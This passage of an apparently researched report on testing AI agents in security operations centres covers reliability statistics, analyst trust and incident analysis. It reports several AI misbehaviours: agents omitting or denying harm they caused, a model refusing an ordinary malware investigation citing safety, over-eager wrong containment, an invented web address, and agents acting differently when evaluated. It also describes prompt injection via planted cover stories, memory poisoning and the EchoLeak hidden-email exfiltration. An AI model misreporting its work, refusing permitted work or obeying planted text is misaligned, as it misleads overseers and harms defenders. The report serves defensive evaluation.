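Some attacks trigger few alerts. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised machines. They designed the attacks so that 60% to 70% of the attackers' actions left traces on the disk without triggering an alert. The models found most of what the alerts pointed to but often missed the changes that triggered none, and no model produced a complete investigation and repair plan for any machine. An ordinary SOC would have no list of the hidden changes to check an agent's report against.

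An agent's own account is not a safe way to establish that its record is clean. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reran incidents in which general-purpose AI agents had caused harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. If only a share *d* of mistakes comes to light, the rule of three's upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*d* × *n*). For an agent that disclosed harm as rarely as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and whose mistakes nobody else noticed, 300 apparently clean actions would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.3% instead of 1%.

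The 300 isolations may also amount to fewer than 300 independent tests. If they came from 15 outbreaks of 20 machines each, and the agent made the same judgement about every machine in an outbreak, it has been right only 15 times. The upper bound on its error rate is then about 18%. Easy cases cause a similar problem. If 290 of the isolations were of laptops with well-known malware and 10 were of file servers, the upper bound for file servers alone is about 26%.

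### Attackers, networks and models change

The rule of three also assumes that *q* stays the same, but attackers will try to raise it. Canale tested this by having a second language model play the attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's file path or the stated reason for a login, and tried again if the defending model did not close the alert. Against the smaller of two Gemini models, the attacker got 22% of the alerts closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. (These figures leave out alerts that the model closed without the attacker's help.) Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed at the first attempt and no more in three further attempts.

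The texts that worked were plausible cover stories, such as a note that a debugging session was part of an approved urgent fix. Crude instructions to ignore the alert rarely succeeded. A SOC whose past intruders tried only once would have a record close to the 22%, which is little evidence of how it would fare against an intruder who keeps trying. Real intruders can't usually see a verdict on an alert, but they will notice when an agent isolates their machine.

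New kinds of attack are harder to detect even when nobody is trying to fool the system. Canale wrote ten new attack types after tuning the detection rules. The rules had detected 85% of attacks of the earlier types but detected only 22% of the new ones. The detection rate of a more elaborate method, which combined weak signals across linked accounts and machines, fell from 97% to 30%.

Ordinary changes to a network can be just as disruptive. In one experiment, Canale used real files to test a malware classifier that reads a program's raw bytes. The classifier flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% of those built with a family of tools that Canale had left out of the training data. A company could cause the same jump just by adopting new software. A classifier based on file structure performed much better, so the effect depends on which features a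 detector has learned to use.

Updating the underlying model can change how the agent performs. Wang and colleagues tested several successive versions of the same models, and most newer versions did better on average. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on detection overall, at 79.0% against 78.2%. But on a machine attacked through Windows remote desktop, it scored 59.9%, down from 77.8%. On another, infected through a malicious software package, Opus 4.7 refused to work, citing safety, where Opus 4.6 had scored 81.5%. Each scenario is a single machine, so the fall on remote desktop could partly be chance, but the refusals occurred on every attempt. A SOC that had installed the update because of the higher average would have had an agent that refused to investigate that kind of infection.

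Retraining can also improve an agent's apparent performance while making it more likely to miss unfamiliar attacks. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, then used reinforcement learning to improve it. The share of false alarms it closed rose from 89% to between 94% and 99%. For attack types absent from its training, the share of attack alerts it wrongly closed also rose, from 36% to between 43% and 86% in six training runs. Canale suspects the cause was the scoring system, which favoured closing an alert whenever the model thought an attack less than 40% likely.

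### Reliability beyond the success rate

A live record normally contains one attempt at each incident. If the agent would have handled a given incident correctly only three times in five, the record may still show a plain success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore repeat each task and vary its conditions. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

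| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts end the same way | Average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with small changes | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
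| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

If a SOC replays the file-server migration five times and the agent correctly leaves the server connected in four, *s* is 0.8 and the consistency score is 0.36. An agent that wrongly isolated the server every time would score 1, the maximum. The score is designed this way because staff can find and put a limit around a mistake that always happens, but an intermittent one is harder to plan for. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money.

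Robustness covers faults in the agent's tools, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions. An agent that is right in 80% of cases normally and 60% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording. For predictability, an agent that wrongly identifies ransomware with 90% confidence loses 0.81 on that case, compared with 0.36 if its confidence was 60%.

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that caused grave harm in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99 for safety.

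The first version of the paper reported results for 14 models released over 18 months, on two sets of tasks. The later version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects the consistency formula. The main finding in both is that accuracy rose much more than reliability. In the later version, reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general research tasks.

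Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules than older ones, and most models handled faulty tools well. But many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded, and even the newest often failed when they repeated a task they had just solved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

None of these tasks involved defending a network, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks on the agent. The customer-service results rest on 26 tasks, and a language model judged the safety violations. The findings suggest that higher accuracy does not guarantee steadier behaviour, but they don't show how steady a security agent would be.

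### Agents that contain too much

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured what defensive agents do when they have the power to act. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine and tries to take data. The agent has 15 steps in which to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and file a report. Some of the evidence contains text that the attacker has planted to mislead it. Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each:

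| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also took containment actions against harmless machines, domains or accounts. They took 46% to 62% of containment actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target. Planted text that suited the context influenced the agents' actions in 15% to 25% of cases, while obvious commands seldom worked, much as in Canale's experiments.

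The error rates are imprecise because each model was tested on only 40 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong containment runs from about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and from about 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's rate was clearly lower than GPT-5.2's, but the test cannot reliably distinguish it from Gemini 3's. The true intervals may be wider, because the paper reports using 40 standard-difficulty evaluation scenarios but lists only 20. If Barnes ran each of those 20 twice, the 40 episodes are not independent.

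The headline rates give the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, so GPT-5.2's 82.5% does not mean that 82.5% of its actions were wrong. All four models made a little over four wrong containments for every ten correct ones. The scoring has no penalty for failing to contain an attack and limits the penalty for wrong containments. DeepSeek 3.2 received the highest overall score despite wrong containments in 65% of episodes, and Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained model, received the lowest. Barnes warns against using the overall score to decide whether to deploy an agent.

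Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones do well on some defensive tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on questions about two recorded intrusions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the points, Claude Fable 5 88%, and three versions of GPT-5.6 between 84% and 92%. But the questions have been public since 2017, and some models could answer a substantial number without looking at the data, so their training may have included the answers. Most questions also came with findings from earlier in the investigation.

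Results are much worse when the agent has to work out what to look for. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a test by the security company Simbian, in which 11 leading models searched Windows records for attacks. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious activity for every attack tactic. Across more than 880 runs, no model passed.

None of these newer tests let a model isolate a machine, so they don't show whether the latest models still take containment actions as freely as those in OpenSec. A SOC should not assume that better investigation has fixed the problem.

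### Building a more informative record

A SOC can plant its own attacks instead of waiting years for real ones. The testers know what the agent should find, so they can also count its misses. Begimher and colleagues' software replays patterns from 129 real incidents in purpose-built cloud accounts, along with harmless administrative work that looks suspicious. A SOC could also run real ransomware on a disposable server one night and an approved mass renaming of files the next. If the agent caught all of 300 varied planted attacks, the SOC would have shown in a few weeks that the agent misses fewer than 1% of such attacks.

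The planted attacks have to be varied. Begimher and colleagues created their 794 cases by changing details of 129 patterns, such as names, regions and timing. A perfect result would imply an error rate below 0.4% if all 794 cases were independent, but only below 2.3% if each pattern counted once. The attacks should also look real because, as the Five Eyes agencies warn, an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated.

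Planted attacks that follow a fixed script show little about how a system would handle an opponent who adapts. To test that, a SOC needs red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and Canale's results suggest giving them several attempts and some feedback. The number of attacks they try to hide also matters. In Canale's most cautious design, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and a persistent attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks. That is encouraging, but seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

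Keeping a separate record for each type of action and attack would also help. Amazon's agent raised false alarms on about 52% of harmless cases involving suspicious files, but only 17% of those involving misconfigured systems. (These rates are approximate, since the category rates add up to about 100 false alarms and the overall total is 85.) The agent might reasonably act alone on misconfigured systems and ask for approval on suspicious files. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, and only two came from an attacker gaining higher privileges, which is more dangerous. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown almost nothing about how well the system handles attackers gaining privileges.

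Splitting the record leaves less evidence about each category. If a SOC divides 300 clean isolations equally among six categories, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% for the whole record to 6% for each category. It makes sense to separate laptops from payroll servers, because a mistake does very different amounts of harm on each, but not to keep separate records for two models of laptop.

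An autonomous agent needs retesting after each update. If the agent isolates 20 machines a week and its vendor changes the model every quarter, each version will handle about 260 isolations. A clean record over that many is enough to show an error rate below 1.2%, but no version will last long enough to show a rate below 0.1%. Earlier versions' records are probably still of some use, since successive versions have much in common. The SOC can also save past incidents, including the harmless ones, and run both versions on them before switching. Thirty saved cases give a 96% chance of exposing a new fault that affects one case in ten, and about 300 give a 95% chance of exposing one that affects one case in a hundred.

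Tests like these can also show whether a change to the agent's design has helped. Tsegai and colleagues kept the same GPT-4.1 model but added a second agent to challenge each proposed verdict and a third to decide. The third agent demanded stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. The share of attack alerts missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, and the share of all alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%. The improvement is too large to be chance, but they had designed the new version after studying mistakes on the same 1,247 alerts, so it may do less well on new ones. A SOC that tunes its agent on saved incidents will have the same problem, and should set some aside for the final test only.

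## How analysts' trust responds to successes and failures

Even a well-tested agent may need an analyst's approval before it isolates a server. The SOC may know the agent's error rate from tests on hundreds of saved incidents, but the analyst on duty will probably judge it by what she has seen it do. Experiments since the early 1990s show that trust responds to reliability, but unevenly. A failure that people notice usually affects their trust more than a success does, but a failure they miss may have no effect.

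### Experiments in a simulated dairy

The founding experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants ran the plant and could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust.

Lee and Moray reported one of these experiments in 1992. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's thesis from the same year, found that both temporary and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and See explain that the largest drop came immediately and a smaller effect lingered. If a fault continued, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it. When the automation became reliable again, trust rose but did not fully recover.

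Operators were more inclined to take manual control when they had little trust in the automatic controllers and high confidence in themselves. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in use of the automation. An experienced analyst might therefore overrule an agent that a newcomer would accept, even if the newcomer trusts it no more than the experienced analyst does.

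*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a similar plant, in which any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent equipment. If people treat security agents the same way, an analyst who catches an agent inventing a web address in a report may also start to doubt its decisions to isolate machines, but not the firewall's decisions to block traffic.

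The predictability of a fault can affect trust as much as its size. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An analyst can learn to expect an agent to flag the same backup every night, but she can't prepare for one that isolates a different healthy server every few weeks.

Attempts to repeat Muir and Moray's work have only partly succeeded. Muir and Moray found that trust depended at first on faith that the automation would cope with future situations, and only later on its dependability and predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), a thesis that included a replication with 12 male students, concluded that faults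 had relatively small effects on trust in this kind of task. It also cites studies of automated driving in which trust recovered fully. There is good evidence that visible faults lower trust, but the size and duration of the drop vary.

One reason trust may fail to recover is that people who switch to manual control can no longer see how the automation performs. Lee and See suggest this explanation for the 1992 result. A SOC can avoid this by returning its agent to shadow mode after a bad week, so analysts can see whether it has improved.

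### A formula for trust after each outcome

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the main findings of this research into a formula. They represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Its shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*, which work like running totals of good and bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's average:

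trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

Each success adds a fixed weight *s* to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed weight *f* to *β*. If *f* is larger than *s*, a failure generally changes trust more than a success does.

Suppose an analyst starts with *α* and *β* both at 2, and that *s* is 1 and *f* is 5. These weights are only illustrative. After 20 correct isolations and one mistake, her trust changes like this:

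| Point in the record | *α* | *β* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| After 55 more successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

It takes 55 successes to make up for one mistake. If successes and failures had equal weights of 1, the same mistake would lower trust only to 0.88, and 11 successes would restore it.

Over a long period, trust in this model settles at a level that depends on the agent's reliability, *r*:

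long-run trust = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

With equal weights, this is *r*, so trust settles at the agent's reliability. With a weight of 1 for successes and 5 for failures, trust settles at 0.64 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and at 0.95 for one that is right 99% of the time. The more an analyst weights failures over successes, the further her trust stays below the agent's success rate. That may still be sensible if a wrong isolation does much more harm than a correct one does good.

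Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. The participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes. Guo and Yang also identified three types of participant: the "Bayesian decision maker", the "oscillator" and the "disbeliever".

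The model assumes that people see how each task turned out. If the agent dismisses a real attack and nobody notices, the analyst may count the dismissal as another success and trust the agent more.

Analysts could also lose trust in an agent whose decisions are sound. If a justified isolation has a weight of 1 and a needless one a weight of 5, trust in the agent that isolates servers at a 10% chance of infection would settle at about 0.02. A SOC could reduce this loss of trust by telling analysts beforehand how many needless isolations to expect, since Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault.

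The order of events doesn't affect the final totals. If the agent fails on its first isolation and then succeeds 20 times, *α* and *β* still end at 22 and 7, and trust at 0.76. But trust is only 0.22 after that first failure, and an analyst who stops using the agent then will never see the 20 successes. Lee and See cite evidence that early experience has a lasting effect: when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, trust stays lower than the later performance would justify.

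### Early errors and unnoticed errors

Researchers have run few controlled experiments on how security analysts' trust changes after a system succeeds or fails. Roden and Layman (2020) note in *Cry Wolf* that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%, and that research links many false alarms and few real events to worse human performance. They built an open platform for testing analysts, with a dataset drawn from real alarms at a university, and ran a first controlled experiment to assess the dataset's quality. Researchers can use the platform to vary the false-alarm rate and measure the effect on analysts, but the first experiment provides little evidence about how analysts' trust changes.

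In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) asked participants to sort a series of alerts with help from an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. The researchers logged participants' decisions and response times, and periodically asked them to explain their reasoning. People who saw several correct recommendations early on often began accepting the tool's advice almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed less and described later decisions as "obvious". People who saw an early error tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even when it later performed well.

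Participants also accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and they moved towards automatic acceptance faster when high-confidence recommendations were frequent. A SOC could therefore increase reliance on its agent by changing "may be ransomware" to "ransomware detected", without making the agent any more accurate.

These findings fit the older research, but the study is weak evidence for them. Malamas and Koutras give neither the number of participants nor any effect sizes in their account of the method and results, and some participants were not professional analysts. The paper states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved identically for all of them, but it does not explain how only some participants encountered an early error. Some may have noticed the error or taken it seriously while others did not, in which case the error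 alone did not cause the lasting scepticism.

An experiment outside security shows that people may react little to errors. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden observer sometimes degraded its answers. Software estimated each person's trust after every step, based about 85% on their decisions to accept or reject the answers and the rest on their own ratings. The estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 degradations. After the other nine, it sometimes fell and sometimes rose, although the screen showed a trustworthiness score for the system that dropped when the observer recorded a flaw.

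This seems to contradict Muir and Moray, who found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust. A likely explanation is that faults in a pump are easier to see than flaws in a well-written answer. The estimate was also fairly coarse, and Ding and colleagues did not design the study to measure cause and effect. A security agent can make both kinds of error. Everyone who uses a server notices when the agent wrongly isolates it, but a false detail in a report looks much like a true one.

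### What analysts kept from an agent's reports

Banstola and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a working SOC. During the last four months of their 14-month fieldwork, they offered their report-drafting agent to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. They then compared the agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets dated up to 31 July 2026.

Overall, analysts kept some of the text more often (91%) than the verdict (67%) or the recommendation (69%). They usually made an all-or-nothing choice about the text. The researchers scored how much of each draft analysts kept. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same machines and addresses. The score was at least 95% in 59 tickets and below 75% in 28. Analysts often kept nearly everything except the recommended action.

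The figures for verdicts and recommendations look different when separated by what the agent concluded. The number of agreements in each row follows from the counts that Banstola and colleagues report:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed with verdict | Analyst deleted recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |
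| Total | 108 | 72 | 34 |

The benign drafts contained no action to delete, so including them makes analysts appear to have accepted recommendations more often. Analysts deleted the recommended action in 34 of the other 70 tickets, in two of them because the action had already happened. They never added an action or replaced one with something stronger. If the agent had been asking for permission to contain attacks, the analysts might have refused a large share of its requests.

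This selective acceptance suggests that the analysts were using their own judgement. One analyst also asked where a suspicious web address named by the agent had come from, and discovered that the agent had invented it. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Banstola and colleagues take this kind of evidence as some reassurance about over-reliance.

The analysts' agreement with all 38 benign verdicts is less reassuring. Most alerts are harmless, so the agent may have been right every time. But over-reliance would produce the same records, because an analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict leaves an attack unexamined. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided. The study can therefore show that analysts resisted unnecessary action, but it can't establish whether they would have caught an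 attack the agent missed.

Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the tickets. All six had worked in the SOC for at least six months, but most of its analysts were part-time students, so "experienced" here means only modest experience. Use of the agent was voluntary, so they may have withheld alerts it seemed likely to get wrong. The researchers had warned them to treat its output as support for their own decisions, and management had not officially approved the tool, so analysts used it at their own risk and had good reason to be careful. They might check its output less if their employer endorsed the agent and expected them to close more tickets.

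### Evidence that analysts could check

At first the analysts barely used the agent. It reported its search results as text, which they were unwilling to rely on even when it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which defeated the purpose of having the agent.

The researchers noticed that analysts always attached screenshots of their sources to their reports. They changed the agent's software so that whenever the agent looked something up, a separate browser took a screenshot of the relevant page. The language model could write only text, so it could not have made up the image. Analysts could then confirm a result by looking at the screenshot instead of searching again.

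The first ticket with screenshots was on 28 May, about a month after the analysts gained access. Use then began to grow, and in the last four weeks of the charted period, analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the agent. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later tickets. The median score for surviving text was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it.

Only three tickets came before the change, so comparing the scores proves very little by itself. During those months the analysts also became more familiar with the agent, and the researchers later revised its default instructions. The better evidence that screenshots mattered is that analysts had objected to not having them, the researchers saw attitudes change when the screenshots arrived, and analysts kept attaching them to their reports.

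Analysts could also write their own instructions for the agent, setting the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. Drafts written under these instructions had a median score of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original default. People may trust a system more when they can shape it. But it could also be that enthusiastic analysts were more likely to write instructions, or that analysts edited less when the layout already suited them.

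Hahn and colleagues also attribute their analysts' move from scepticism to regular use partly to the output becoming easier to interpret. But they cite an earlier study in which analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool and became no more accurate with it. Analysts seem more likely to use a tool regularly if it shortens their checking, for example with a good screenshot that saves them a search, than if it only gives them an explanation to read.

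Evidence that is easy to check can still support a wrong conclusion. In the malware link case, the agent treated a reference in the alert as though the malware had been on the computer. A screenshot of the malware's page would have been genuine and correctly described a dangerous program, but it would not have shown that the program was on that computer. To catch the mistake, the analyst needed to look for evidence from the computer itself.

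Lee and See describe a study in which pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when the advice included detailed pictures. Banstola and colleagues measured whether screenshots made analysts more willing to use the drafts, but not whether they helped analysts find errors. A SOC could test this by planting mistakes in some drafts, with and without screenshots, and counting how many mistakes the analysts find.

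### How steady success weakens checking

Over-reliance was a central concern in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues. Practitioners had long worried mainly about false positives, but as they delegated more to language models, they worried more about attacks going unnoticed because people had stopped checking. The interviewers asked all 25 practitioners to assess over-reliance as one of five risks, which may have made it more prominent. The responses are also opinions about what might happen, not measurements of missed attacks.

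The experiments give the concern some support. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee similarly found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Checking trusted automation less often is partly a sensible use of time, but it becomes a problem when people check so little that they miss the failures that should have lowered their trust. Lee and See point out that trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults.

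Researchers often use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept automated recommendations too readily, and "habituation" for the weakening of their response after repeated exposure. The two can reinforce each other. An analyst who has approved 200 justified isolations may expect the next one to be justified too, and may also have stopped reading the warning on the approval screen.

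Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitoring highly reliable automation often missed its failures when they had other tasks to do, but caught almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. The first experiments used inexperienced participants and unrealistically frequent faults, but researchers got the same results when they repeated them with experienced pilots and with rare faults. Most analysts are closer to the participants who had other tasks, since they approve isolations while handling a queue of other alerts.

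Analysts can reasonably skip some checks. If an agent is wrong in one request out of 200 and a proper check takes five minutes, an analyst would spend nearly 17 hours on checks for each mistake she found. If a wrong isolation costs 20,000 dollars, each check saves 100 dollars on average, which is worth five minutes of her time. If it costs only 200 dollars, each check saves one dollar on average, which is not. Lee and See mention a similar argument, that people who monitor imperfectly may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. But the organisation bears the cost of a wrong isolation, while the analyst feels the pressure of the queue, so she may skip checks that her employer would want.

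A more reliable agent can lead to more uncaught mistakes if analysts relax and check its work less carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them wrong, and analysts catch 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. After an update, only 20 requests are wrong, but the analysts now catch only 30% of the errors, so 14 get through. The numbers are invented, but they show why a SOC should measure the combined performance of the agent and its analysts, as well as the agent's error rate.

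Weaker checking also affects decisions about the agent's authority. In the staged plan for the server agent, one condition for letting it act alone was that analysts seldom refuse its requests. A low refusal rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right, or that analysts approve almost everything. In the example, more mistakes get through after the update, yet refusals would fall from 40 to 6 per thousand even if analysts refused only faulty requests. The agent would therefore appear to have improved greatly. Refusals are useful evidence only if the SOC also knows how many errors its analysts catch.

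### Keeping analysts attentive

Reminders to be careful may have little effect. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the chatbot's screen showed users a reminder to verify the output whenever the software estimated that their trust was too high. The warning on its own left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. This figure does not measure how many errors people caught, and the software's estimate of excessive trust was uncertain. Still, a permanent message that the agent can make mistakes is probably a weak safeguard, because it looks the same whether the current recommendation is good or bad.

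More specific information is more likely to work. Lee and See recommend showing how the automation's past performance depends on the situation. They cite research in which pilots who knew that an aircraft predictor was only partly reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the predictor and the raw data. An approval screen could state that the agent has been right in 290 of 300 isolations of laptops but only 12 of 20 isolations of file servers during maintenance, a difference that the overall success rate of 94% would hide. The analyst would then have a reason to check requests to isolate file servers during maintenance more carefully.

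The agent's wording should also match the strength of its evidence. "60% likely to be ransomware" is more useful than a confident sentence that reads the same at 60% and 99%, provided the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. The SOC should test them before displaying them, because a precise but poorly calibrated percentage could increase reliance without improving judgement.

Short periods of manual work are among the better-supported ways to help people notice when automation fails. In one flight-simulator experiment that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated display of engine status while doing other tasks. One group had to take over the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at detecting failures of the automation. Nobody seems to have tested this with analysts and security agents, but a SOC could easily try it by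 having analysts investigate some alerts without the agent's help.

Suppose a SOC handles 100 alerts a day and its agent saves analysts eight minutes on each. If analysts investigated five of those alerts without the agent's help, they would spend 40 more minutes a day. The agent could investigate the same five in the background, with its verdicts hidden until the analysts had recorded their own. This would give the SOC the independent comparison that Banstola and colleagues lacked. Choosing the five at random would also avoid the bias that arises when analysts pick the alerts they expect the agent to handle well.

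Most of those alerts would be harmless, so this would reveal few missed attacks. Planting attacks and, as Ghanem proposes, inserting known errors into the agent's reports would test analysts on the cases that matter most. The errors should include attacks wrongly judged harmless as well as needless isolations. Analysts should learn the result soon after each test. Otherwise an analyst who accepted a planted error would remember it as another success and trust the agent more.

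## Whether logs can explain why an agent failed

Some mistakes will get past both the agent and its analysts, and the SOC then has to decide what to change. An investigator needs to establish what the agent did, why it did so, and who could have prevented it. For the wrongly isolated file server, the log is enough to establish what the agent did. At 02:07, the agent cut FS-07 off from the network during an approved migration and ended 212 users' sessions. The log is less useful for explaining why, because several explanations fit the same entries. To find out who could have prevented the isolation, the investigator may need records that the agent never had any contact with, such as an old email in which someone refused to give it access to the change calendar.

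People often confuse describing a failure with explaining it. For example, "the agent mistook a migration for ransomware" mostly restates the mistake. The SOC can't tell from that statement whether to give the agent access to the calendar, rewrite its instructions or replace the model.

### Three classes of cause

Air-accident investigators treat a crash as the end of a chain of causes, which may run from an airline's management to one pilot's error. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply the same idea to AI agents. They sort causes into three classes, and list the records an investigator needs to check each one:

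| Class | What it covers | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the harness that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, change logs, logs from parts of the harness |
| Contextual factors | How someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information it could get | User's prompts, outside content, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
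| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

An agent's written reasoning and actions can also help investigators identify the other two classes, system and contextual factors. Cognitive errors are closest to the failure itself, but they arise from these factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent wrote or did, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

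The classes overlap. Their main use is to suggest repairs that different people could make. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, for example, the developer can improve the filter on the agent's inputs, and the company using the agent can block the page.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep for investigators who ask. Prompts and design documents are often too sensitive for a widely shared report. Companies should keep complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer if someone opens an investigation or if the agent does risky work. An agent that can isolate servers would presumably count as risky. Investigators may also need to reconstruct the incident, which requires access to the same model version with the same settings.

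Without these records, Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public information that the harness had neither filtered the email nor stopped the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second.

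Even complete records may not explain a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company had all its own documentation, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

### Reporting the whole trajectory

An agent can fail through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, therefore propose that incident reports describe the agent's trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls, memory use and outside events that led to the failure. They developed the proposal with input from 23 experts from universities and industry. They focus on attacks against agents, but think the same description could work when the agent itself causes the harm.

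Their list goes beyond that of Ezell and colleagues. It includes everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the identity it used for each tool call, the person or agent that delegated the task, and the messages between agents. For tools and autonomy, they want records of both what the design allowed and what actually happened. An investigator could then discover, for instance, that an agent meant to wait for approval had been acting without it since a faulty update.

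If an agent has memory, the trajectory may need to start long before the incident. Suppose that in January an intruder gets an agent to store a note that mass renaming on FS-07 is routine. In August the agent reads the note and dismisses real ransomware. The August log would show the dismissal and perhaps the note, but not where the note came from. If the SOC kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, the record of the note's origin would be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out this risk.

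When a group of agents fails, there may also be no faulty part to find, because each model can work as its designers intended while the failure comes from how the models interact. Pustozerova and colleagues call their list preliminary and leave open which items should be mandatory. They also warn that attackers who know what a report contains may design attacks that leave none of that information behind.

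### The file server, from timeline to causes

To apply these ideas to FS-07, the investigator first assembles a timeline from several sources. The details here are again invented:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Head of the SOC lets the agent isolate ordinary servers alone | Policy register |
| Previous afternoon | Administrator installs a signed migration tool | Server's software log |
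| 02:06:20 | Migration tool starts renaming files | Migration tool's log |
| 02:07:20 | Detection rule 22 raises an alert | SIEM |
| 02:07:27 | Change calendar refuses the agent's request | Agent's log, calendar's log |
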